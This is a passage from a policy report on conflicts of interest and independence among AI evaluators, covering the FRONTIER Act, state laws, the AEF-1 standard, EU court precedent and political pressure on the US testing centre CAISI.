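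Despite these drawbacks, review can make a result harder to dismiss. A company that saw the draft and had its objections printed has less reason to call the test unfair. Companies do make such complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the British institute but objected that its methods and CAISI's were not standardised, according to Raconteur. A review of results would come too late to answer that objection, because the two governments would have to agree on methods before testing, ideally with comments from companies and academics.

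The public's trust depends more on what it can read. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default and let others repeat their tests where feasible. Repeating a test would be more convincing than a reviewer's signature, but it requires access to the model and the tasks. According to the AI Security Institute, participants at a meeting of government testers' international network treated how much to release as an open question, because a detailed method can also help people reproduce a dangerous capability.

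The testing body's agreement with a developer could set many of the rules for the developer's review of results. It could give the developer five working days to report factual errors and ask for trade secrets to be removed, and require the testing body to answer each request in writing. If the developer missed the deadline, the testing body would publish the results without the developer's reply.

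## Private evaluators that governments license or rely on

A government with too few testers of its own can hire private evaluators, license them, or rely on what they publish. These evaluators often negotiate access and publication with the developers, who may also own a stake in them or pay their fees.

Conflict-of-interest rules work differently for organisations than for individuals. A person with a conflict can sell her shares or leave the room. An organisation can keep a conflicted employee away from a test, but that doesn't remove a conflict created by the organisation's own income. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the companies that build frontier models largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays for it and what the public sees.

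The best-known example of a conflict of interest created by payment comes from accounting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

The need for access can influence even an evaluator like METR, which takes no payment from AI companies. METR works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so both could lose information if a company stopped cooperating with METR. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators admit to her that they are careful because they hope the companies will invite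 them back.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on both the evaluators themselves and who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access. It recommends written access terms that last several years. An evaluator with three years of guaranteed access can publish a harsh report in the first year without losing access to the next model.

Evaluators' staff may also hope to work for the companies they test. Cooling-off periods can limit this conflict of interest for government staff, but private evaluators set their own rules unless a law or contract sets them.

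### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI became known for supplying the labelled data that developers use to train their models. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose it as the first outside company to test models under an agreement with the institute. Scale's research lab and the institute would develop the tests together. Developers could volunteer a model for testing and decide whether to share the results with safety institutes in other countries. Scale presented the arrangement as a way to test more models without the government building as much testing capacity of its own.

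Scale AI already had a conflict of interest because OpenAI, Google and Meta bought its data. It could have lost a customer over a harsh test report.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Meta's shares carried no votes, but Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work and kept his seat on Scale's board. Within days, news organisations reported that Google planned to stop buying data from Scale and that OpenAI was winding down its own orders. Data orders can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model, so both companies had reason to worry that Meta would learn their plans. An evaluator can learn more than a data supplier because it may work with the model itself before release.

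It is unclear what became of Scale's testing role. CAISI, the institute's successor, has since made agreements directly with developers, and it published its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as its own work. The arrangement with Scale therefore seems to have mattered little after the summer of 2025. Meta's investment may not be the reason, since the Commerce Department renamed the institute and changed its priorities the same month Meta invested.

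Google and OpenAI could protect themselves by switching to other providers. A government that relies on a private evaluator needs to decide beforehand what happens if the evaluator's owner changes, especially when developers must use a government-approved evaluator.

### Two kinds of checker in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require developers above a certain size to hire a compliance auditor, who checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), which judges whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough.

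| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Licence | None | From the Commerce Department |
| Rule on ties | Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other | Independence from the AI industry |
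| Rule on pay | Payment may not depend on the results | Left to regulations |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

An auditor has a narrower question to answer than an IVO. If a framework requires the company to test every new model for biological risks, an auditor can look for the records. An IVO has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Honest assessors could easily disagree about that tradeoff, so a biased one would be hard to catch. This is a good reason for the bill to set a stricter independence test for IVOs.

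The bill's ban on financial interests between an auditor and its client would clearly rule out shares in either direction. It is less clear whether the ban covers consulting, because the bill doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture, which Anthropic brought in to supply evaluators, also sells services built around Anthropic's models. It could audit Anthropic's compliance if the term covers only investments, but not if it covers that business too. Since 2002, American law has barred financial auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and the bill's sponsors could copy that rule.

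The auditor's report would also have to list the staff involved, their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing them. The developer would publish a redacted version, so outsiders could learn about a conflict that the law permits.

### Getting and losing a licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and have 180 days to write the detailed rules. The rules would have to require IVOs to report their funding and revenue sources. IVOs would also have to audit their staff and leaders to show that they are independent enough of the AI industry.

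An applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown it was independent of the industry. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO for the work they did. Otherwise an IVO could give its most sensitive tests to a firm that would not have qualified for a licence.

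The bill does not define "the artificial intelligence industry". On the strictest reading, an IVO would lose its independence by accepting a fee from any developer. That can't be the intention, because the bill directs developers to hire IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether the industry includes cloud providers, chip makers, investors in AI companies and foundations whose donors own AI shares.

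The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if a material change compromised the IVO's independence. A deal like Meta's purchase of nearly half of Scale would be an obvious example. The duty to report funding would help officials notice smaller changes, such as a donor starting to supply most of a non-profit's budget.

An IVO would also lose its licence if it had verified models whose risks turned out not to be acceptably controlled, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives an IVO a selfish reason to be strict, which may partly offset its wish to keep the client. It could also lead IVOs to protect themselves by recommending long lists of minor changes, and the developer might then miss the change that mattered.

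Expert panels, each covering one or more catastrophic risks, would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking evaluators' licences. The Under Secretary would write the procedures for forming the panels, and the bill sets no conflict-of-interest rules for their members. Officials would need to ask whether a panel member, such as a biological weapons specialist, works for a developer that the applicant would assess or for another evaluator that wants the same clients.

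### Reports and further limits

Each IVO report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could still object, but the government would already have the assessor's own wording. The IVO's lead assessor would certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material, and that the IVO had no conflicts of interest as defined by the regulations.

The developer would then have 14 days to describe its planned response to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that response was enough. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This would be a useful check on an assessor that favored the developer if officials gave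 the work to a different IVO, but the bill does not require them to do so.

The public would see less of the report than the government would. The developer would publish it within 30 days with its own redactions, for instance to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. If federal officials or participating state attorneys general thought the redactions went too far, the Under Secretary could review them. Journalists and academics could not seek such a review, and the bill exempts the government's copies from freedom-of-information requests.

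IVOs would have a legal right to timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and developers could impose only narrowly tailored security restrictions. This would do much to solve the problem Bauer-Kahan described, because a company could not deny an IVO access during its work. Compliance auditors would also have a right of access, but the developer could restrict their note-taking and copying. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine a review or its credibility.

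The developer would still choose its own IVO, and apparently pay it. The bill bans linking payment to results only for compliance auditors, so the Under Secretary would have to add such a ban for IVOs. The bill also sets no limit on how long an IVO may serve the same developer, and no cooling-off period for assessors who leave to work for a developer. In American financial auditing, the lead partner must rotate off an audit after five years, and a firm can't audit a listed company whose chief executive worked on its audit for the firm in the previous year.

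Another gap concerns dependence on a single client. British standards bar a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of its fees. An IVO would need at least ten clients to meet that limit, but there may not be ten developers in the world above the bill's upper thresholds.

IVOs could reduce this dependence by taking clients outside the AI industry. Kalkar and colleagues argue that IVOs should also assess the AI systems that ordinary companies use, for example to screen job applicants. They were writing mainly about everyday harms, but an IVO with such clients would also find it easier to manage without any one developer. Kalkar and the three colleagues all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a clear interest in a larger market.

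The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small non-profit might refuse work that could bankrupt it. But fear of lawsuits is also one of the main reasons auditors resist pressure from their clients, and protection this broad would remove most of that fear. A cap on damages would preserve some of it.

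### The bill's status

The FRONTIER Act was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. In September, Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair of the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote. Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as a proposal in November.

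In June, members of Congress circulated a discussion draft that would have given CAISI the main role in licensing IVOs. CAISI would then have licensed organisations that compete with it for the same few testers. The July bill gives the role to the new Under Secretary instead, though that official would work in the same department as CAISI.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning third-party audits and independent verification of catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The summary lists laws in California, New York and Illinois among the targets.

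### California and Illinois

California and Illinois have each passed part of what the FRONTIER Act would do. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, lets an organisation apply to a state agency for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO). Applicants must demonstrate expertise and independence and document their methods. Organisations that want to act as IVOs need the designation by 2028, but the law doesn't require any developer to use an IVO.

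A second California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A register lets officials see who the auditors are, but registration alone doesn't show that an auditor is independent.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have qualified professionals independently audit their assessments of catastrophic risk every year from 2028.

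| Measure | Must developers use an outside assessor? | Does a government approve the assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Yes |
| California AB 1405 | No | Registration only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large frontier developers | Not through a licence |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it | Yes, large and very large frontier developers | Yes for IVOs, no for compliance auditors |
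| White House accord | Voluntary pledge by six companies | No |

The California and Illinois laws might work quite well together, because a company could use a California-designated independent verification organization (IVO) for its Illinois audit. Each law is weak alone because California's IVOs may have few clients, or only clients who expect a good result, and a developer in Illinois could look for the most accommodating firm that meets the state's description.

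The FRONTIER Act would probably override the Illinois audit requirement but might not affect California's designation scheme, because it puts obligations on evaluators rather than developers. If Congress took too long to license IVOs, developers could be free of the state audit before the federal assessment began. The bill allows up to a year between the first licence and the date when developers must first hire an IVO.

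Other states are more cautious. Connecticut's pilot can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's standards, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful. Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

### The White House accord

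In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to NPR, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their companies' safety practices. The pledge is voluntary and no uniform set of rules governs the evaluators, so each company can decide for itself whether an evaluator counts as independent.

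The accord may still make a difference, because a company that has promised in front of the president to get an outside assessment will find it awkward not to get one. But it could keep the promise by using a firm that earns most of its income from that company. Meta could even use Scale, and would have to defend that choice only to the press and the public.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that under legal requirements, companies tend to do the minimum needed to comply, and assessors can find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. He has a point about cooperation, but in a voluntary system an unwilling company can end the assessment.

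### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in December 2025. The standard covers independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report*.

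AEF-1 requires, among other things, that the company whose system is under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or one of its direct competitors. An equity stake held by a competitor must also be disclosed.

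AEF-1 bans control by the company under test and relies on disclosure for most other ties. The EU's rules for its Scientific Panel are similar in that they ban contracts and require experts to declare other ties. But Commission officials read those declarations and can refuse a candidate, whereas evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter calls for evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with frontier companies, and that accept no payment contingent on their findings. It also calls for full editorial control and more than one evaluator in each company. The letter is a request to the companies, and signing it creates no binding obligations.

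### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces their funding and careers. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He gives the example of Page Hedley, the head of the evaluator Guidelight, who previously worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds work on AI risk.

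He compared this to a charity with oil money paying for inspectors of BP and Shell, and asked whether a reasonable outsider would trust the inspectors. He took that test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, where the standard is whether a reasonable outsider given a full account of a staff member's conflicts would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

The comparison is fair about appearances but simplifies the donors' motives. Many of them fund this work because they think AI could be catastrophically dangerous. A donor like that might prefer an alarming report, even if he also owns shares that would benefit from a reassuring one. Outsiders who know who the donors are can therefore see that a bias is possible, but not its direction.

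People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which he read and found unimpressive. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) opens with an invented story about a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator with a grant from their father's charity. While he is testing her model, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that he would lose both the job and the next evaluation if he wrote an unfavorable report, so he writes a favorable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

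Bak-Coleman's objection about jobs is his strongest, since the checklist question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the company last month, or has an offer to start next month, can truthfully answer no. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the checklist recorded a "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR apparently disclosed the talks itself, since its disclosures seem to be Bak-Coleman's source. But a federal employee in the same position would have had to stop work on Anthropic's models.

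Another of his examples is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and contributed to a May 2026 report that covered OpenAI. The checklist published with the report doesn't mention his OpenAI job. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that either evaluator's work was biased, and he says he is criticizing the structure. The Forum could fix this by adding two questions, one about recent jobs or consulting and one about current job talks. PNAS, a scientific journal, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

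He also points out that the ban on control covers only the company under test. OpenAI could in theory control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. The closest real example involves an investment, with no public evidence of control. Anthropic invested in 2025 in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would assess it from inside. If Anthropic still owns the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar the work.

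The Forum's letter covers this case better because it rules out ownership by any frontier company, though it is unclear whether a small stake counts as ownership. Under the FRONTIER Act, Goodfire could probably be OpenAI's compliance auditor, since neither would have a financial interest in the other, but it might not qualify for an IVO licence because Anthropic owns shares in it.

Family ties are a smaller problem and easier to fix. The brother in the story has given away his shares, so he has none to report, but he presumably still cares how his sister's company does. The EU panel's declaration form wouldn't require him to name her either, because its definition of close family leaves out siblings. Asking about any relative with a large stake in the company would cover both cases.

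The two remaining objections are harder to answer with a checklist. An evaluator that discloses its need for future access still depends on the company, so a legal right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would help far more than disclosure. An evaluator could disclose its donors' stakes, but it may not know what they own, and a foundation's investments can change between the grant and the test. The Forum could at least ask evaluators to name their largest donors and any AI holdings that are publicly known.

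### Scale AI under each set of rules

These rules would lead to different outcomes for Scale, given its history. Most of them didn't exist in 2025, so the table shows how they would have applied.

| Rule | Before Meta's investment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | Probably eligible, unless data contracts count as a financial interest | Not eligible to audit Meta; the same doubt about other customers |
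| FRONTIER Act, IVO licence | Doubtful, because AI developers were major customers | Almost certainly refused or revoked |
| AEF-1 | Allowed, with disclosure | Doubtful for tests of Meta's models; allowed for others, with disclosure |
| Forum's letter | Ruled out by its other business with developers | Ruled out by that business, and probably by Meta's stake |
| White House accord | Up to each company | Up to each company |

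Only the Forum's letter clearly excludes Scale in both columns. It would also exclude many consulting firms, which often have the staff to do this work but also do other business with developers. Because the field has only a few dozen evaluators, a government might reasonably accept one that has small contracts with developers and disclose those contracts. Accepting an evaluator that sells its main product to the companies it tests is much harder to justify.

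Non-voting shares complicate the AEF-1 row. Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes, so it might have claimed that it didn't control the company. But a 49% owner whose AI chief sits on the board can influence an evaluator without voting shares. A fixed limit on ownership, such as 5% for any developer, would be easier to apply than a test of control.

### Who should pay

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compared AI evaluation to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. The US government officially recognized the big rating agencies at the time. The same problem could arise under the FRONTIER Act, because a developer could still shop among licensed IVOs.

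She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* makes a similar proposal, with a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. An evaluator paid from a pool has less reason to please any one company. But if the industry's association decides who gets the money, the evaluator has a reason to please the industry, and could be reluctant to report a flaw that every developer's safeguards share.

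Who chooses the evaluator may therefore matter as much as who pays. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign rating agencies to certain new bonds instead of letting sellers choose them. The final law required only a study, and regulators never adopted the system. Critics had worried that agencies guaranteed a share of the work would have less reason to do it well.

A similar system would be simpler for frontier AI because there are few developers to cover. The FRONTIER Act would already let the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee to cover registration costs. Congress could extend the fee to pay for assessments and have the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each developer for, say, three years. IVOs would then not have to compete for developers' business, though they would have a new reason to please the Under Secretary.

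## Enforcing the rules, and the government's own interests

The officials who apply conflict-of-interest rules can check a member's shares and contracts reasonably well. They are in a much weaker position when their own superiors want a particular test result, a conflict that declaration forms do not cover.

### Checks, breaches and removal

The secretariat of the EU's Scientific Panel must identify and manage conflicts of interest during members' terms. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The Commission's regulation gives the secretariat no investigative powers, so it relies on members' disclosures and public information.

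The regulation also requires the Commission, when it appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, to consider whether this could affect her impartiality in panel work she is already doing. If she tests a model for the AI Office, for example, she should probably not help write the panel's opinion on the same model. The Commission would give that work to another member.

The Commission may dismiss a member who no longer meets the rules on independence or confidentiality. If it does, it appoints a replacement from the reserve list for the rest of the term. Dismissal is optional, so the Commission could instead give the member a warning or different work. The other members have no vote. The regulation does not provide for an appeal, but EU law generally entitles people to a hearing before an authority acts against them, and a dismissed member could probably go to court.

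Outsiders who discover an undeclared tie can write to the AI Office or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration but cannot force the Commission to act. The regulation doesn't settle what happens to an opinion the member has already helped to write.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's ethics officials advise CAISI's staff, and the Justice Department prosecutes breaches of section 208, which carry up to one year in prison, or five if wilful. An employee who breaks only the impartiality regulation faces discipline from her agency. In Britain, the institute's managers handle most breaches through staff discipline.

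### The Hopveus case

ICCL relied on a dispute about a medicine when it warned that AI companies could overturn decisions based on the panel's advice. In 2018 the French company D & A Pharma applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) advised against approving it. The company asked the committee to reconsider, and the committee consulted a group of outside experts before advising against the drug again. The European Commission refused the application in July 2020.

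The company objected to two of the experts. One was leading the European part of a late-stage trial of another company's drug for alcohol dependence, and the other was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. The EU's General Court dismissed the complaint in 2022, reasoning that the group had reached its conclusions together, that neither expert had led it, and that the company could not point to any biased remark.

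The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected this reasoning in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (March 2024). Under the court's test, an EU body must offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt as to any bias". A company does not have to prove that an expert was biased, which it usually couldn't do because the discussions are confidential. One member with a conflict of interest is enough to taint the procedure, even if the whole group signs the opinion.

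The EMA had argued that it needed the best specialists. The judges accepted that it had broad discretion to weigh expertise against impartiality. But it could not use the wish for more experts as a pretext for weak restrictions, and the restrictions had to match the importance of each interest. An expert working on a rival product could not join the group without restrictions.

The Court of Justice overturned the General Court's ruling because of how that court had treated the conflicts, but it annulled the Commission's refusal for a different reason. The EMA had promised in its published guidance to consult its standing group on psychiatry when an applicant asked for this in time and gave reasons, and it had convened a temporary group instead. The judges therefore never decided whether the conflicts alone would have been enough to annul the refusal, and ICCL's account that a company won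 because experts were not impartial is only partly right. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), describes both defects, so a quick reader could easily miss the difference.

The conflicts might well have been enough to make the decision unlawful. The judges repeated an earlier ruling that a conflict of this kind can do so. In that case, in 2019, the same court annulled part of a Commission decision because the lead assessor worked for a German authority that was in a legal dispute with the company.

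### An AI company's challenge

Suppose the Scientific Panel sends the AI Office an alert about a developer's new model, and the Commission puts the model in the stricter legal class as a result. The developer's lawyers read the panel's published declarations and find that one of the three members who drafted the alert holds a €200,000 research grant from a direct competitor. The developer sues within the deadline of about two months. The table shows how the Commission's likely defences fared in the medicines case.

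| Commission's defence | In the medicines case |
|---|---|
| Thirty other members also voted for the alert | Rejected |
| She did not lead the work | Rejected |
| Nobody can show that she said anything biased | Rejected |
| She complied with the published conflict rules | Not enough, because officials must apply those rules in a way that guarantees impartiality |
| The panel needed her expertise | Can justify a lighter restriction, but not an inadequate one |
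| The AI Office reached the same conclusion from its own tests | Did not arise |

The last defence is probably the best. The judges stressed that the expert group could have a decisive influence on the EMA's opinion and, through it, on the Commission's decision. The panel has less influence if the AI Office repeats the tests with its own staff and gives its own reasons. But this takes time, and the AI Office asks for outside advice partly because it has too few experts of its own.

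The first row is hard to reconcile with Kai Zenner's argument that the panel needs to be impartial only as a group. A court might accept a few members with minor, well-managed ties, but it would not accept one member's serious conflict just because the others had none.

The judgment helps a developer most when the expert's tie is to a competitor. The judges reasoned that refusing Hopveus could be worth a lot to the company behind the rival drug. AI developers compete more obviously than the makers of the two alcohol drugs. The General Court had not considered those drugs rivals, because one was for people who wanted to drink less and the other for people who wanted to stop. A business can switch from one company's AI model to another's in a day, so a grant from any large developer could raise doubts about a panel member's work on all the others.

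A developer would have a weaker case for disqualifying a researcher it had itself funded, because any bias would presumably be in its favour. Companies are therefore less likely to be able to disqualify critics by giving them grants, although they might still try.

An expert's ties to a university are less of a problem. In a 2023 case about the same agency, the Court of Justice held that a university hospital does not count as a drug company just because it has a small unit that can make medicines, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023). By analogy, a professor should not lose her seat merely because another department of her university has released a language model.

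The ground on which D & A Pharma won may be the easier one for a developer to use. EU bodies must normally follow the procedures they publish, and the Scientific Panel must publish its rules of procedure. If those rules required a recorded vote on an alert and the chair took silence as consent, a court could annul the resulting decision even if no member had a conflict of interest.

Winning might not help a developer much, though. D & A Pharma waited three years and eight months after the refusal for a judgment. A lawsuit does not normally suspend the Commission's decision in the meantime, and by then a developer would probably have replaced its model several times. The judges also refused to order the EMA to reconvene the old psychiatry group, because they can annul a decision but cannot tell an EU body how to retake it. The Commission could start again with members who had no ties. The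 judgment would be most useful to a developer fighting a large fine, because it could get the money back.

### What the medicines agency changed

The judgment immediately affected other drugs. On 11 March 2024, three days before the ruling, a group of neurologists had advised the EMA on lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug. The EMA annulled that advice, and a hearing planned for 19 March with the drug's maker did not take place, according to Alzheimer Europe (2024).

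The EMA then rewrote its conflict policy, and the new version has applied since May 2025, according to EMA's *Handling conflict of interests*. Keeping an expert out of the vote is no longer enough to deal with a serious conflict. EMA's presentation *Revision of Policy 0044* (2025) explains that restrictions should cover the discussion as well.

BioMed Alliance (2024), which represents medical research societies, warned during the consultation that the changes could reduce the number of highly qualified experts and so lower the quality of the advice. The FDA's drug committees seem to have lost expertise after Congress tightened their rules, which gives this warning some support.

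The AI Office could learn from this before the panel issues its first alert. Its officials can already bar a member from a discussion as well as a vote. Barring every member who has a grant from the developer concerned or one of its main competitors would deprive the panel of some expertise on that alert, but letting them take part might lead a court to annul the decision later.

### When the government has the conflict

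Governments promote domestic AI companies, buy AI models and sometimes have disputes with the companies that make them. Testers might therefore face pressure to go easy on a company the government likes, to be hard on one it dislikes, or to publish only results that make foreign models look bad.

All three governments have their own interests in the AI industry. The British department that runs the AI Security Institute is also responsible for growing the country's AI industry, and in 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The European Commission enforces the AI Act against companies that are mostly American while it funds their European competitors. The US Commerce Department both tests American AI and promotes its export.

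Membership rules rarely cover the government's own interests. Section 208 covers the financial interests of an employee, her family and certain organisations connected to her. If a superior told her to soften a report for political reasons, she would have no financial interest to declare. Recusal would not help either, because her replacement would have the same superior.

### CAISI in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI seemed to be in a fairly strong position, having just signed new testing agreements with three companies. Its director, Chris Fall, said, "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Fall had replaced Collin Burns, whom the White House had reportedly pushed out after four days.

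Five weeks later, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out President Trump's June order on testing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal. A short pause would have been reasonable, because the order set up a classified process for cyber tests and officials needed to decide which results could help an attacker. But the White House reportedly finished the framework in August, and in November AP still described the centre as having stopped publishing.

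On 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing results helps other researchers and shows businesses which Chinese models are unsafe. According to AP, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

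Both CAISI evaluations that Budd cited were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They were useful, but a testing centre that published only its findings on foreign models would serve its government's interests even if every finding were correct. Any duty to publish should therefore cover American models too.

In October, The Information reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage CAISI jointly with the department. Three senior CAISI officials would now move to the White House and report to the two men, according to Reuters' summary of the report. In November, two former government officials told AP that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which AP did not name. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, and neither establishes that anyone has moved.

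Cairncross has since left his post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is standing in for him until the Senate confirms a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and Trump has asked him to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. If the reported plan goes ahead, some of CAISI's senior staff could answer to an official who has a reason to want favorable findings about American models.

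CAISI is not well placed to resist pressure. It has only $10 million a year and no permanent director. Its acting head also runs NIST, a much larger agency, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

### The case for a closer link

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to move closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. This is plausible. If testers find that a model can break into power stations, and the developer plans to release it in a week, the testers need to reach someone who can act.

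Supporters also told AP that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Britain's experience supports this argument. When Ian Hogarth took charge of the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, he reported directly to the prime minister, and the taskforce started with £100 million.

The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science and technology advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

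Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders could not tell if it did while the centre publishes nothing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complained in the longer version of AP's report that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required discretion and secrecy. He wanted officials to explain their decisions in public.

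The arrangement's informality is more worrying than its closeness. Under a formal arrangement, staff know who may give them instructions, and Congress knows whom to question. The public's access to records may also depend on which White House office is involved, because the Freedom of Information Act covers the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios runs, but not the president's closest staff.

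### Four safeguards compared

Governments commonly protect technical bodies from political pressure by giving members fixed terms, allowing dismissal only for specified reasons, requiring the body to publish its work, and dividing the power of appointment between two authorities.

| Safeguard | EU Scientific Panel | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Two years, renewable without limit | None for the director | None set by law |
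| Dismissal only for specified reasons | Largely, but the Commission judges whether a member has broken the rules | Not for the director; most career staff have civil service protection | Not for the chair; staff have ordinary employment rights |
| Duty to publish | Yes, for opinions and recommendations, with exceptions | None | None |
| More than one appointing authority | No, though the panel recommends its own chair | No | No |

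The EU panel has the most protection, but the Commission keeps a lot of control, and not only through appointments and renewals. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its own rules of procedure, and the secretariat can withhold an opinion if publishing it would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception could cover an opinion that embarrassed a European developer.

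The British institute has almost no formal protection, because Parliament has never passed a law establishing it. A minister could change its priorities or stop it publishing, as American officials did with CAISI. Its staff are civil servants, who must normally be recruited on merit and must serve governments of any party impartially. That gives them some protection, but the institute's independence still depends largely on ministers' restraint.

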